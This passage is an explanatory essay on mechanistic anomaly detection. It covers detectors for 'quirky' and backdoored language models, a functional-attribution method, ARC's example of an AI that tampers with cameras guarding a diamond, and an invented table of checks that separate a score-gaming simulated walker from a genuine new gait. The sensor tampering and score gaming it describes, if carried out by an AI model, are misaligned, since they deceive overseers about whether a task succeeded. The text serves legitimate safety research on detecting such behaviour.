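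Researchers have since tried simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first set, then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

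No detector worked for every model and task. On arithmetic, the average AUROC for each task was 86–97%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was close to 50% on judging sentiment and on city populations, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (83% for Mistral 7B) as when it gave a wrong one (79%), so it could sometimes detect a good result that came about in the wrong way.

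Most of these detectors looked for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity but did not explain them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods designed to examine the mechanism did not consistently do better than methods that looked only at this activity.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had much better results with a different approach:

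1. Collect a small set of trusted cases, which the model is known to handle in the normal way.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model.
3. Record how each alteration changes the model's error on the trusted cases and its confidence in its original answer to the new case.
4. Calculate how closely the changes are correlated. A low correlation suggests that the new answer relies on a different mechanism.

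Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The AUROC was at least 98% in every test. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the best of four other detectors reached 76%. The method takes more computation than the others and needs cases in which people trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers. They suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then checking what it flags with this method.

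A backdoor is a planted fault, so high accuracy at finding backdoors is little evidence of how the method handles discoveries. In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier normal pictures, altered ones and pictures of an unfamiliar kind. The unfamiliar pictures formed their own clusters, far from the rest, although nobody had tampered with them. The method therefore detects different mechanisms whether or not they are faulty.

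ARC had already recognised this problem. If the original cases include no attempted thefts, a clever new way of stopping a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector might flag "a novel creative solution" as readily as tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, describes an AI system that uses a swarm of tiny robots to recover the diamond from a thief's swarm. The author doubts that any boundary could include this defence among the normal cases and still exclude tampering, and expects false alarms even when a thief brings a slightly different drill.

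Christiano's suggested remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe. They still agree for that reason when a new defence protects it, but a thief who fakes both readings makes them agree even though the diamond is not safe. The test therefore has to determine whether the agreement still depends on the diamond being safe, while allowing new ways of protecting it.

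The former researcher also describes a later ARC proposal, which is to remove part of the AI system's plan and predict what the cameras would show. Half of an honest defence might fail to protect the diamond, but the cameras should then agree that it is gone. If the plan is to tamper with the cameras, carrying out only half of it might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. This test wouldn't penalise a defence for being new. But it could wrongly flag a system that protects the cameras from a thief, because half of that plan would leave some cameras exposed. According to the former researcher, ARC has nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem.

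The walkers' designers could use a simple version of the two-sensor idea by also measuring how far a body's hindmost part travels. An ordinary walker carries its whole body along, so both ends move forward. The same is true of the skipper, despite its new gait. The tower's top lands 18 m away, but its base stays at the starting line.

### The checks in order

Suppose the reviewer knows only that two flagged bodies each scored 18 m, so each is equally likely to be an exploit or a discovery. The results in the table are invented. The repair measures distance from the body's farthest part after the body has settled.

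| Check | Tower | Skipper | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patch of flat ground | 18 m | 18 m | None |
| Repair: let the body settle first | 0 m | 17 m | Tower is probably an exploit |
| Same distance, measured on real bodies | 18 m | 12 m | Wrongly favours the tower |
| Proof that one fall can't explain the score | Fails | Succeeds | Rules out one exploit for the skipper |
| Suspicion score from preferences | 1.8 | 1.4 | Both remain suspect |
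| Usual reason, judged by mechanism alone | No | No | Both remain suspect |
| Distance travelled by the hindmost part | 0 m | 16 m | Confirms the tower as an exploit and supports the skipper |

The repair is the first check that changes the verdict. With the rates assumed earlier, it raises the probability that the tower is an exploit from 50% to 91% and lowers the skipper's from 50% to 34%. Measuring the rearmost part then gives the reviewer a positive reason to accept the skipper, because it shows that the whole body travelled. A recording would settle any remaining doubt about how it moved.

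Both checks depend on the designers wanting bodies that propel themselves. For the team with the rope, the physical test would be the most useful, and the tower would pass it.
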